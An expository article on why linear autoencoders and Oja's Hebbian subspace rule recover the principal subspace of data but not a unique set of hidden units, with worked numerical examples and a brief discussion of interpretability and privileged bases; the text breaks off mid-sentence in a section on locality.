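# Linear Autoencoders and Hebbian Learning: Why They Find the Principal Subspace but Not a Unique Set of Units

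## Background: principal components, subspaces and Hebbian learning

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many correlated measurements with a few numbers that keep most of their variation. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Two simple kinds of neural network come close to doing the same thing. One is the linear autoencoder, which compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them as accurately as it can. The other is a layer of linear neurons that learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Both find the principal subspace, the flat space in which most of the variation lies. In their plain form, though, neither determines which axes describe that space, so two networks can perform equally well with quite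 different neurons.

### Variance and direction

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 2, 1), and can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point. Write x for an input vector with m entries. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) describes a ball on a spring moving back and forth along a line. Three cameras at odd angles film the ball, and each records two coordinates, so every moment yields a vector with six entries. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a way to discover from these vectors that only one thing is changing, the ball's position along the line.

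Principal component analysis first subtracts the mean from each input, so that every input averages zero. The variance of an input, which measures its spread, is then the average of its square, and the covariance of two inputs is the average of their product. The covariance is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when they have no linear relationship. For m inputs, the covariance matrix C is an m by m table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

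Suppose three inputs have covariance diag(9, 4, 1), a matrix with their variances 9, 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros mean that the inputs are uncorrelated. Their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 3, 2 and 1, so the data form a cloud that is longest along the first axis and thinnest along the third.

Variance also makes sense along directions other than the axes. Let v = (a, b, c) be a vector of length 1. Multiplying the matching entries of v and x and adding up the results gives the dot product, which measures how far x reaches in the direction of v. The variance of that number over the data is vᵀCv in matrix notation, and for the three inputs above it comes to

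9a² + 4b² + c².

Because a² + b² + c² = 1, this is a weighted average of 9, 4 and 1. Its maximum is 9, which it reaches only when v points along the first axis. Halfway between the first two axes, at (1, 1, 0)/√2, the variance is 6.5.

PCA picks out the eigenvectors of C. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without otherwise changing its direction, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, explains that a covariance matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another because it is symmetric about its diagonal. We write s1, s2 and so on for the eigenvalues in decreasing order, and u1, u2 and so on for the matching eigenvectors of length 1. These eigenvectors are the principal components, or principal directions, of the data, and each eigenvalue equals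 the variance along its component (*Learning with Covariance Matrices*, 2026). In the example, we can read u1 = (1, 0, 0), u2 = (0, 1, 0) and u3 = (0, 0, 1) directly from C, along with their eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1.

Real data rarely line up with the measurement axes like this. In Shlens's spring example, the long axis of the cloud runs diagonally across the camera's image. But any covariance matrix becomes diagonal when the coordinates follow the principal directions, so the example loses no generality with respect to covariance by starting with a diagonal matrix.

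Even PCA leaves two small ambiguities. The vectors u1 and −u1 are equally valid because the variance along them is the same. The directions are also ambiguous when variances are equal. If the covariance were diag(4, 4, 1), every direction in the plane of the first two inputs would have variance 4, so any pair of orthogonal axes in that plane would be equally valid. Here the variances 9, 4 and 1 are all different, so the principal directions are unique up to sign.

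### The tabletop and the axes drawn on it

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space that passes through the origin. Vectors in a subspace span it if one can build every point in it by scaling the vectors and adding them up. They form a basis if there is exactly one way to build each point.

A subspace has many possible bases, just as a tabletop can have axes chalked on it at different angles. Redrawing the axes changes the pair of numbers that describes a cup's position, but it does not move the cup or the table. Nothing about the subspace makes one basis better than another. In Chen's numerical example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Shlens explains that people use the first pair because it reflects how they gathered the data. A camera that records the point (2, 2) has measured 2 units in each of two directions, not 2√2 along the diagonal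 and 0 across it, although both describe the same point.

The principal subspace is the span of the first k principal directions. For k = 2 in the running example, it is the plane of all points (p, q, 0). Projecting a point onto a subspace moves it to the nearest point in that subspace, so (3, 2, 1) moves to (3, 2, 0), with a squared error of 1. The average squared error over the data is also 1, because the projection removes the third input, which has a variance of 1. The principal plane therefore retains 13 of the 14 units of total variance. Keeping the first and third inputs instead would give an average squared error of 4, and keeping the second and third would give 9.

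None of these figures depends on the choice of axes within the plane. Turning the axes by 45 degrees, to (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, makes the variance along each 6.5, which still adds up to 13. But the two coordinates now have a covariance of −2.5, whereas the coordinates along u1 and u2 had zero covariance. So the principal directions are special features of the data. This does not settle whether a network that has found the plane has any reason to align its own coordinates with them.

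### Rotations and other invertible maps

We can redraw the axes with a rotation or, more generally, with any invertible map. A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves all lengths and angles. Here, rotations include reflections. An invertible map is multiplication by any matrix G whose effect another matrix, G⁻¹, can undo. It can stretch one axis or shear the grid so that squares become slanted parallelograms.

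The point (3, 2) in the principal plane has squared length 13. The 45-degree turn of the axes changes its coordinates to about (3.54, −0.71) but keeps the squared length at 13. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first moves the original point to (5, 2), with squared length 29. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers (3, 2), so the shear loses no information, but it changes lengths and angles. Rotations are a special case of invertible maps that preserve both. This difference matters when training penalizes the size of the numbers in a network, because a rotation preserves the sum of their squares and a shear generally does not.

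### Hidden units, encoders, decoders and the Hebbian rule

A network that compresses its input has an encoder, which turns the input into a code of k numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction of the input. When both are linear, the encoder is a k by m matrix W and the decoder is an m by k matrix V, so an input x has the code Wx and the reconstruction VWx. A hidden unit, or unit, is one coordinate of the code together with the corresponding row of W and column of V. The running example has two units. If the rows of W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the columns of V are the same two vectors, then the input (3, 2, 1) has the code (3, 2) and the reconstruction (3, 2, 0).

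A linear autoencoder is such a network with weights chosen to minimize the average squared reconstruction error. Chen notes that the columns of V span the principal subspace at the optimum, but they need not be the principal directions or even be orthogonal.

A Hebbian rule needs no decoder. It goes back to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them becomes more effective. As a formula, which *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* gives in this form, the change in a connection's weight is

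learning rate × activity at one end × activity at the other end.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and activities of 3 and 2, the weight grows by 0.06. If either activity is zero, the weight does not change. The same is true in biology. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* stresses that, under a Hebbian rule, a synapse does not change when signals arrive at a resting neuron or when the receiving neuron's voltage is raised but no signal arrives. The rule is local, meaning that each connection changes according to the activity at its own two ends, with no error signal from elsewhere in the network.

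Hebbian learning is linked to PCA because a linear neuron's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The product of input and output therefore contains products of pairs of inputs, and the averages of those products are the entries of C. The plain Hebbian rule makes the weights grow without limit, but Oja's rule prevents this.

### Symmetries, and what the data can determine

Training usually means lowering some number, called the objective, such as the average squared error. A symmetry of an objective is a transformation of the weights that leaves the objective unchanged. For example, if an objective depends on two weights a and b only through their product ab, then doubling a and halving b is a symmetry.

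*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) works through the smallest possible autoencoder, which has one input and one unit. The encoder multiplies by a and the decoder by b, so the reconstruction is perfect whenever ab = 1. The weights (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−5, −⅕) all satisfy this, as does every other point on the curve b = 1/a. More data would not narrow the choice, because the error is zero everywhere on the curve for any input.

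A quantity is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it, apart from harmless changes such as the order of the units or their signs. In the one-unit autoencoder, the product ab is identifiable but a alone is not. Swapping two units, or flipping one unit's sign in both encoder and decoder, is harmless because it only relabels the same set of axes. A 45-degree rotation is not harmless, because it mixes the units. Symmetry breaking is any change to the objective, architecture, learning rule or optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that makes formerly equivalent solutions unequal.

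### Why it matters whether the units are determined

People who want to understand a network often examine one unit at a time to see which inputs make it respond. The habit comes partly from neuroscience, where, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), the "neuron doctrine" dominated for about a century and had its most famous successes in the visual system. In a linear network, this approach can mislead. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that one can rotate the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network by any Q and let the next layer undo the rotation, with no effect on the output. In the running example, a researcher might find that unit 1 outputs the first input and call it a detector for that input. But in an equally good network, unit 1 outputs the sum of the first two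 inputs divided by √2, so the label would depend on which solution training happened to reach.

A unit is worth interpreting by itself only if something sets its axis apart. A privileged basis is one that the architecture or the training process treats differently from its rotations, so single units may carry meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this difference to the architecture, for instance to an activation function that acts on each unit separately. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves the code (3, 2) unchanged. If the code is first rotated to (3.54, −0.71), the rectifier returns (3.54, 0), and rotating that back gives (2.5, 2.5) instead of (3, 2). The next layer can no longer undo the rotation, so the two sets of axes are not interchangeable.

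A privileged basis is only a precondition for features of the input to line up with the units, and Elhage and colleagues warn that they often don't, even when the basis is privileged. The privileged directions also need not be the units' own axes, which *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats as one common instance of a privileged basis among others.

Brown and colleagues have evidence that axes can be privileged without being identifiable, meaning that a network can depend on its particular axes while another run of the same training settles on different ones. They took an image classifier with rectifier-style nonlinearities and 92% accuracy, rotated a layer at random, froze it and retrained everything after it, then repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the network did depend on its axes. But when they trained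 networks from different random starting points and paired the units as well as possible, the units did not match closely, and making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match.

Large language models fall somewhere in between. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if these models' axes were arbitrary, looking at single units would reveal no more than looking at random directions. They compared one model with 12 others, matching each unit in one network to its best-correlated unit in the other and testing the matches on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The best rotation they could find gave a far better match than the models'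 own axes did. Between models that differed only in random seed and data order, the gap was close to zero before training and grew during training. The slight privilege of the axes in these models therefore seems to come mostly from training rather than from the architecture.

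## The linear autoencoder trained by gradient descent

As a formula, the average squared reconstruction error that a linear autoencoder minimizes is

L(W, V) = average of ‖x − VWx‖².

Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes the slope of this objective, or loss, with respect to each weight, takes a small step downhill and repeats. The loss contains no eigenvectors and does not require orthogonality, yet minimizing it recovers the principal subspace.

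### What the loss determines

The optimal weights can be computed without training. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, obtained them directly from singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization that gives the principal directions of the data. They also concluded that nonlinear hidden units are useless for this task. If the decoder is linear, every reconstruction is a combination of the k columns of V, whatever code the hidden units produce, so all reconstructions lie in one k-dimensional subspace. The closest point to x in that subspace is the projection of x, and no k-dimensional subspace has a smaller average projection error than the principal one. Nonlinear units can therefore at best approximate linear ones, for instance when their inputs are small enough to stay on a nearly straight part of the response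 curve.

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, then described the whole landscape of the loss, including every point where the slope is zero. Let U be the m by k matrix whose columns are u1 to uk. The best product VW is UUᵀ, the projection onto the principal subspace, and the weights that achieve it are

V = UG and W = G⁻¹Uᵀ

for any invertible k by k matrix G. Every other point of zero slope is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. So there are no local minima in which gradient descent could settle for a worse answer.

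The proof begins by holding the decoder V fixed, with its k columns linearly independent. The best encoder W then maps each input to the code that V decodes to the nearest point in the span of those columns, so VW is the orthogonal projection P onto that span. The error is the total variance minus the variance that P keeps.

With W fixed instead, the loss is a bowl-shaped function of V, again with a single lowest point. Where the slope is zero for both matrices, both conditions hold, and together they imply PC = CP. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, the entry of PC − CP in row i and column j is Pᵢⱼ(sⱼ − sᵢ), so if the eigenvalues all differ, every off-diagonal entry of P is zero. A diagonal projection has only ones and zeros on its diagonal, so P keeps k of the eigenvectors and discards the rest. In the running example, it can keep u1 and u2, u1 and u3, or u2 and u3, with errors of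 1, 4 and 9 respectively.

The networks with errors of 4 and 9 are not at local minima. In the network that keeps u1 and u3, which has an error of 4, u3 can be tilted slightly towards the missing u2, to (u3 + εu2)/√(1 + ε²). The variance along the tilted direction is (1 + 4ε²)/(1 + ε²), which exceeds the variance of 1 along u3 for any nonzero ε. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1.03, so the error drops from 4 to about 3.97. The same kind of tilt lowers the error whenever a network keeps a direction of low variance while leaving out one of higher variance.

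The slope is also zero at some points where the network uses fewer than k dimensions. In the example, the error is 14 when all weights are zero and 5 when the network keeps only u1. These points are saddles too, and training slows down near them. Baldi, in *Linear Learning*, pointed out that saddles with lower error are harder to leave because fewer directions lead downhill. Kunin and colleagues give a formula for the number of downhill directions, counting changes to the plane itself and ignoring the weights that describe it. The formula gives two for the plane of u2 and u3, but only one for the plane of u1 and u3. Baldi and Hornik thought training was unlikely to get stuck, because the usual procedure estimates the slope from one or a few training examples at a time, and the resulting noise helps to push the weights off a saddle.

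The theorem assumes that the data have mean zero, that C has full rank and that its eigenvalues are distinct. Baldi and Hornik considered these assumptions mild and treated tied eigenvalues in an appendix. A tie makes the best subspace ambiguous only when it is between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. With two units and covariance diag(4, 4, 1), the top two eigenvalues tie but the best plane is unique. With diag(9, 4, 4), the second and third tie, so every plane that contains u1 is optimal.

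### One minimum, many networks

Different choices of the matrix G give different individual units. The table lists four networks, all at the global minimum, with x1 and x2 denoting the first two inputs of the running example.

| Unit 1 computes | Unit 2 computes | Code for (3, 2, 1) | Variances | Covariance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 | (3, 2) | 9 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/√2 | (x2 − x1)/√2 | (3.54, −0.71) | 6.5 and 6.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
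| x1 + x2 | x2 | (5, 2) | 13 and 4 | 4 | 1 |
| (x1/3 + x2/2)/√2 | (x2/2 − x1/3)/√2 | (1.41, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top row has G equal to the identity, so its units are the principal components. The next row uses the earlier 45-degree rotation. The network with code (5, 2) uses the earlier shear, so its G, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), is not orthogonal. Its decoder, with columns (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), undoes the shear. The bottom row shows that uncorrelated units need not be principal components, since its two units are uncorrelated but neither is a principal component.

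Unit 2 computes x2 with the same encoder weights in both the top row's network and the network with code (5, 2), but its decoder column is (0, 1, 0) in the first and (−1, 1, 0) in the second. Setting its output to zero raises the error from 1 to 5 in the first network and from 1 to 9 in the second. Researchers often remove a unit to measure its contribution, but here the result depends on what the other unit computes, even though the two networks compute the same function.

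Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a rather "random" G, not the identity. They thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and that it also explained why the hidden units seemed to share the work evenly. This prediction was informal and not part of the theorem, but a random rotation could produce the even sharing. If G is a rotation, each unit's variance is a weighted average of s1 to sk. With many units, a random rotation spreads the weights thinly, so the averages come out similar unless a few eigenvalues dominate. The units then appear to share the work equally even when the principal directions differ greatly in variance.

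### Why the loss cannot select the units

The argument behind these examples is short, and it does not depend on squared error.

The output VWx, and therefore any loss that compares it with a target, depends on the weights only through the product VW. Replacing V with VG and W with G⁻¹W, for any invertible k × k matrix G, leaves this product unchanged. Every minimum therefore belongs to a continuous family of minima with k² dimensions, one for each entry of G. That is 4 dimensions for the two-unit example and 10,000 for a network with 100 hidden units. If a property of a single unit, such as its weights, its variance or the input to which it responds most strongly, varies within this family, the loss does not determine it.

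As with the one-unit autoencoder, more data cannot single out one solution from the family. Testing on new data cannot either, because Baldi and Hornik note that the error on a new input depends only on its distance from the principal subspace, which the whole family shares. Adding linear layers adds more solutions. Baldi showed that a deeper linear network has the same optimal product of weight matrices and still no local minima, but that product can be factored in even more ways.

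With a single hidden unit, G is a number, so the unit's direction is identifiable and only its scale is free. That direction is u1, which Oja had already obtained in 1982 from a Hebbian rule for one neuron. With two or more units, the individual directions are no longer identifiable.

There are two possible replies to this argument. The argument is about the loss, and training involves more than a loss. The argument also leaves much for the data to determine, including the subspace.

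### Does training pick a solution?

Every training run ends at some particular set of weights, so something must pick them. In linear networks one can say quite precisely what does. Imagine gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which is known as gradient flow. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that gradient flow keeps the matrix

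D = WWᵀ − VᵀV

constant from start to finish, extending a result already known for fully linear networks. The diagonal entries of D compare each unit's squared encoder weights with its squared decoder weights. To see why D stays constant, write E = (I − VW)C, where I is the identity matrix. Moving downhill changes V at the rate 2EWᵀ and W at the rate 2VᵀE. By the product rule, WWᵀ and VᵀV then both change at the rate 2(VᵀEWᵀ + WEᵀV), so their difference does not change at all.

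In the autoencoder with one input and one unit, D is a² − b², and the minima lie on the curve ab = 1. If training starts at (a, b) = (0.1, 0.2), D is −0.03, and the weights end at about (0.99, 1.01). If it starts at (2, 0.1), D is 3.99, and they end at about (2.06, 0.49). The starting point therefore determines where on the curve training ends, and small initial weights lead to nearly equal final weights.

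With more units, substituting the family of solutions into D gives D = (GᵀG)⁻¹ − GᵀG. This equation has exactly one valid solution for GᵀG, so the starting weights determine GᵀG. If the starting weights are close to zero, D is too, and GᵀG must be close to the identity. G is then almost orthogonal, which means it is close to a rotation or a reflection. (If the weights started at exactly zero, they would never move, because the gradient there is zero.) In the table, the top two networks have D = 0. The network with code (5, 2) has a D with rows (1, 2) and (2, −1), so small starting weights cannot lead to it. For two units, D has three independent entries and removes three of the four degrees of freedom, leaving only an angle and the choice between a rotation and a reflection.

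Analyses of learning in linear networks usually do not determine this leftover rotation. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered models first, assumes that the layers start out balanced, with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix between them, and argues that any sufficiently small initialization approximately satisfies this assumption. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the singular values, which measure how strongly each layer stretches its inputs along particular directions, then either grow together in all layers or stay close to zero.

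While the weights are tiny, their components along u1 grow at a rate proportional to 9 and those along u2 at a rate proportional to 4, so the network learns the first principal direction first. The units' weights along u1 all grow at the same rate, so they roughly keep their initial proportions, and u1 does not get a unit of its own. Suppose the encoder and decoder both begin with weights of 0.002 and 0.001 between the first input and the two units, and the other weights are similarly small. Unit 1 will then end with about twice unit 2's weight on the first input, and the units' variances will be roughly 8 and 5. A different random initialization would divide the total variance of 13 differently.

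There is also a more general reason why training cannot single out an angle. If a second run starts with the first run's units rotated by Q, so that its encoder is QW and its decoder is VQᵀ, the second network is still the first rotated by Q after every step of gradient descent. When the initial weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution with mean zero, the two starting points are equally likely, so every rotation of the final units has the same probability. With small initial weights drawn this way, Baldi and Hornik's "random" matrix is nearly orthogonal and has no preferred angle.

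Real training takes finite steps, and *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) points out that D is no longer exactly constant. It drifts at each step by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. Du and colleagues studied the closely related problem of factoring a given matrix into two, and proved that the drift stays small if the steps shrink quickly enough. The symmetry between rotated runs holds for steps of any size, but an optimizer such as Adam can break it because it scales each weight's step separately.

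Training does pick a solution, and a researcher can accurately describe the units of one trained network. But it would be a mistake to attribute the units' angle within the principal subspace to the data, because it comes from the random initial weights.

### Can one study the subspace instead?

The other response is to study the space the units span instead of the individual units. This works well for a linear autoencoder because the product VW is identifiable and determines which part of any input the network keeps and what error it makes.

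Applying PCA to the reconstructions recovers the principal directions, whatever the units are. In the running example, the reconstructions have covariance diag(9, 4, 0) for every G, so PCA returns u1 and u2. Applying PCA to the codes is less reliable. The code covariance has the right eigenvalues, 9 and 4, in the rotated network, but eigenvalues of about 14.5 and 2.5 in the network with code (5, 2). In the bottom row of the table, both eigenvalues are 1, so the codes alone don't show which direction had more variance.

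This is a problem for anyone who compares networks by the geometry of their codes. In the top two networks of the table, the codes for the inputs (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are at right angles. In the network with code (5, 2), they become (3, 0) and (2, 2), which are only 45 degrees apart. G therefore changes how similar the two codes are, even though it doesn't change the reconstructions.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how far this freedom goes in linear networks with two layers of weights that learn to map inputs to targets. Their theorems require the hidden layer to have at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers, so they do not directly cover an autoencoder that compresses. In both cases, an invertible map can be inserted between the two layers of weights, but a wide hidden layer adds another kind of freedom because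 it can also carry information that the task does not need.

Braun and colleagues trained networks to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. When the only constraint was that the outputs be correct, they could arrange the items' hidden codes in the shape of an elephant. They then examined the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, and those with the smallest combined size of hidden codes and output weights. Within each class, the hidden codes are unique up to a rotation. Rotations preserve dot products, so the data fully determine the table of similarities between items, but not the individual units.

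The distinction affects standard methods in neuroscience. Researchers often test whether two systems process information alike by measuring how well a linear map predicts one system's activity from the other's. Any two optimal autoencoders with the same k have codes related by an invertible linear map, so this prediction is perfect. In the wider networks that Braun and colleagues studied, the prediction score depended mainly on which classes of solution they compared, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. When they let a network drift among equivalent solutions, a linear decoder fitted to its initial codes soon failed. They argue that changes in a brain's activity patterns over time need not mean that what it computes has changed.

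They found similar freedom in a nonlinear network. They trained a network with 1,024 rectified hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then changed it so that its hidden activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set. They built this solution deliberately, so it shows that such solutions exist, not that training tends to find them. In the original network, which they had trained from small initial weights, the similarities between codes reflected the digit classes.

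Braun and colleagues tested several pressures that might lead ordinary networks to a sensible geometry. They found that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden codes to reflect the task, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the running example, adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every weight raises the average error by about 0.68 in the top two networks, by 0.94 in the one with code (5, 2) and by 1.89 in the one in the bottom row. Noise in the weights therefore penalizes some choices of G more than others, much as a penalty on large weights does, but the penalty is exactly the same for the top two networks, which differ by a rotation.

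## Oja's neuron and the subspace rule for several neurons

A single Hebbian neuron with the right correction learns the first principal direction, up to a sign that depends on its starting weights. A layer of such neurons learns the principal subspace. Different starting weights can rotate the layer's units within that subspace but cannot stretch or shear them, so the layer has less freedom than a linear autoencoder.

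### From the plain Hebbian rule to Oja's rule

A linear neuron with weight vector w and input x outputs y = w·x. Under the plain Hebbian rule, each input changes the weights by ηyx, where η is the learning rate. The squared length of w then changes by 2ηy² + η²y²‖x‖², which is never negative, so w never gets shorter.

The average of yx is Cw. In the running example with η = 0.01, each step therefore multiplies the three weights by 1.09, 1.04 and 1.01 on average. If all three begin at 0.1, after 100 steps they average about 553, 5.1 and 0.27. The weight vector's direction is then very close to u1, so the only problem is its length.

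Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, began with a common remedy, which rescales the weights to length 1 after every step:

new w = (w + ηyx) / ‖w + ηyx‖.

He suggested that real synapses might have a similar limit because they compete for resources such as receptor molecules, membrane surface and energy. He then simplified the formula for small η. If w has length 1, the squared length of w + ηyx is 1 + 2ηy² plus a term in η². Dividing by the length is therefore nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy². Multiplying out and dropping the terms in η² gives Oja's rule:

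change in w = η(yx − y²w).

With w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the input (3, 2, 1) and η = 0.01, the output is 3.4. Exact rescaling gives new weights of about (0.629, 0.777, 0.030), and Oja's rule gives about (0.633, 0.776, 0.034). The weights from Oja's rule have a length of 1.001, so the rule keeps the length close to 1 without explicit rescaling.

The change to a single weight wᵢ is ηy(xᵢ − ywᵢ). It depends only on the input at that connection, the neuron's output and the weight itself, so the rule is still local. The subtracted term shrinks the weight toward zero, and does so faster when the neuron responds more strongly.

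### Why one neuron settles on u1

If the weights change slowly compared with the inputs, one can replace the products in the rule with their averages. The average of yx is Cw and the average of y² is wᵀCw, so

dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w.

Oja used earlier theorems to argue that the actual, noisy weights converge to the same limit as the solution of this equation if the learning rate shrinks suitably over time (in proportion to 1/t, for example) and the inputs are reasonably well behaved.

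The equation controls length and direction separately. The squared length of w changes at the rate 2(wᵀCw)(1 − ‖w‖²), so the length approaches 1 whether it starts above or below 1. The component aᵢ of w along uᵢ changes at the rate (sᵢ − wᵀCw)aᵢ. Because wᵀCw is the same for every component, it cancels from the ratio aᵢ/a1, which decays as e^(−(s1 − sᵢ)t). In the running example, a2/a1 decays as e^(−5t) and a3/a1 as e^(−8t). If a neuron starts with five times as much weight on u2 as on u1, its weight on u2 is about 3% of its weight on u1 at t = 1.

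The component a1 never changes sign, so w converges to u1 if a1 starts positive and to −u1 if it starts negative. If a1 starts at zero, it stays there and the neuron settles on a lower principal direction, but the slightest disturbance sends it towards u1 or −u1. This argument requires s1 to be strictly larger than s2, and under that condition the data determine the neuron's final weights up to sign.

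### The same neuron as a small autoencoder

Oja's neuron has no decoder, but its rule closely resembles gradient descent on an autoencoder with one hidden unit and tied weights, meaning that the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Its reconstruction of x is yw, and its error is the vector e = x − yw. The downhill direction for half the squared error is

ye + (w·e)x.

The ye term comes from changing the decoder, and (w·e)x comes from changing the encoder. Since w·e = y(1 − ‖w‖²), the encoder's term vanishes when w has length 1, leaving ye = y(x − yw), which is Oja's rule. The match is exact at length 1 and approximate elsewhere, which is why Pehlevan, Hu and Chklovskii (2015) describe the rule as approximate gradient descent in *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Neural Network for Linear Subspace Learning*.

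Tying the weights also fixes the scale in the autoencoder with one input and one unit. Its solutions lay on the curve ab = 1, and setting a = b leaves only (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

### Several neurons at once

Running k copies of Oja's rule side by side would be useless, because every neuron would end at u1 or −u1. Oja (1989), in *Neural networks, principal components, and subspaces*, extended the rule to a layer by making the neurons share one reconstruction. The layer's outputs are y = Wx, its reconstruction is Wᵀy, and every neuron learns from what the whole layer has failed to reconstruct:

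change in W = ηy(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ.

This is the subspace rule. Averaging over the inputs gives

dW/dt = WC(I − WᵀW),

which is Oja's equation again when k = 1.

The principal components are a fixed point of this equation, and so is every rotation of them. To check this, let W = QUᵀ, where the columns of U are u1 to uk and Q is any orthogonal matrix. Then WᵀW = UQᵀQUᵀ = UUᵀ, which does not depend on Q. With S = diag(s1, ..., sk), the other factor is WC = QSUᵀ. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore QS(Uᵀ − UᵀUUᵀ), which is zero because UᵀU = I.

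In the running example, turn the two units by 45 degrees, so that their weights are w1 = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and w2 = (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The average change in the first neuron's weights is

Cw1 − (w1ᵀCw1)w1 − (w1ᵀCw2)w2.

Here Cw1 = (9, 4, 0)/√2, the first neuron's variance is w1ᵀCw1 = 6.5, and the covariance of the two neurons is w1ᵀCw2 = −2.5. Since 6.5w1 − 2.5w2 is also (9, 4, 0)/√2, the change in w1 is zero. Without the second neuron, the last term would be missing and w1 would change at the rate (1.77, −1.77, 0), which would turn it towards u1.

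By Baldi and Hornik's theorem, the autoencoder's solutions can differ by any invertible matrix G. Solutions of the subspace rule, like those of an autoencoder with tied weights, can differ only by an orthogonal matrix. For k units, this leaves k(k − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is one for two units (the rotation angle) and 4,950 for 100 units.

### How the starting weights set the rotation

As with gradient descent on the autoencoder, rotating the starting weights by Q rotates the final weights by Q, because Q cancels from WᵀW and multiplies both sides of the averaged equation. If the two neurons of the running example start with weights (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), the averaged equation keeps each vector's direction and grows it to length 1, so the neurons become the principal components. If both starting vectors are turned by 45 degrees, the neurons finish at w1 and w2, still turned by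 45 degrees. With less regular starting weights, the neurons' relative directions change during learning, but the result still depends on the starting weights.

The subspace itself does not have this dependence. One can write the solution of the averaged equation as

W(t) = A(t)W(0)e^(Ct),

where A(t) is an invertible k by k matrix that starts as the identity. The factor W(0)e^(Ct) is what the plain Hebbian rule would have produced. It amplifies u1 and u2 more than u3, so the plane that the neurons span tilts towards the principal plane, with the remaining tilt shrinking as e^(−3t) or faster in the running example. The matrix A(t) only mixes the neurons, which keeps their weights bounded without moving the plane.

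Absil (2004), in *Continuous-time flows on quotient spaces for principal component analysis*, separates such a motion into three parts: movement of the subspace, changes in the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, and rotation within the subspace. Once the weight vectors are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to one another), the subspace rule produces only the first part, so the neurons move only as much as the subspace does and stop when it stops.

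### What mathematicians have proved about convergence

These calculations describe the averaged equation, whose behaviour from arbitrary starting weights took years to establish. In *On stochastic approximation of the eigenvectors and eigenvalues* (1985), Oja and Juha Karhunen proposed a way to estimate several leading eigenvectors from a stream of random samples. Their method is a noisy counterpart of a standard numerical method that repeatedly applies a matrix to several vectors at once. According to *Global Convergence of Oja's Subspace Algorithm for Principal Component Extraction* (Chen, Hua and Yan, 1998), that work first linked the step-by-step algorithm to the averaged equation, and Oja's 1989 paper showed that the layer's weight vectors become orthogonal. In a 1992 survey of such algorithms and their stability, Oja still described their behaviour from general starting weights as a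 challenging problem.

In *Global Analysis of Oja's Flow for Neural Networks*, Yan, Helmke and Moore (1994) proved that the weights under the averaged subspace rule converge exponentially fast to a fixed point from any starting values. They also proved that from almost all starting values this fixed point spans the principal subspace, as Oja had conjectured. In two examples they worked through, the final weights depend explicitly on the initial ones. The averaged rule therefore settles on one rotation instead of drifting among equally good ones, and one can calculate that rotation from the starting weights.

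Small numerical errors can undo the exceptions to "almost all." Chen and colleagues started three neurons with weight vectors that spanned only a plane. After 1,500 steps, the vectors spanned the plane of the top two principal directions. After 1,000 more, they spanned the space of the top three, because rounding errors had added the missing dimension.

In practice, a learning rule changes the weights in finite steps, and large steps can make the weights grow without bound. Suppose a neuron has one input, which is always 10, a weight of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01. Oja's rule changes the weight to −4 and then to 56, and its magnitude keeps growing. In *Stability of Oja's PCA Subspace Rule*, Karhunen (1994) derived exact conditions on the learning rate that keep the weights bounded.

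### The problem of locality

The subspace rule is less plausible than Oja's rule as a model of the brain. The change in the connection from input j to neuron i is

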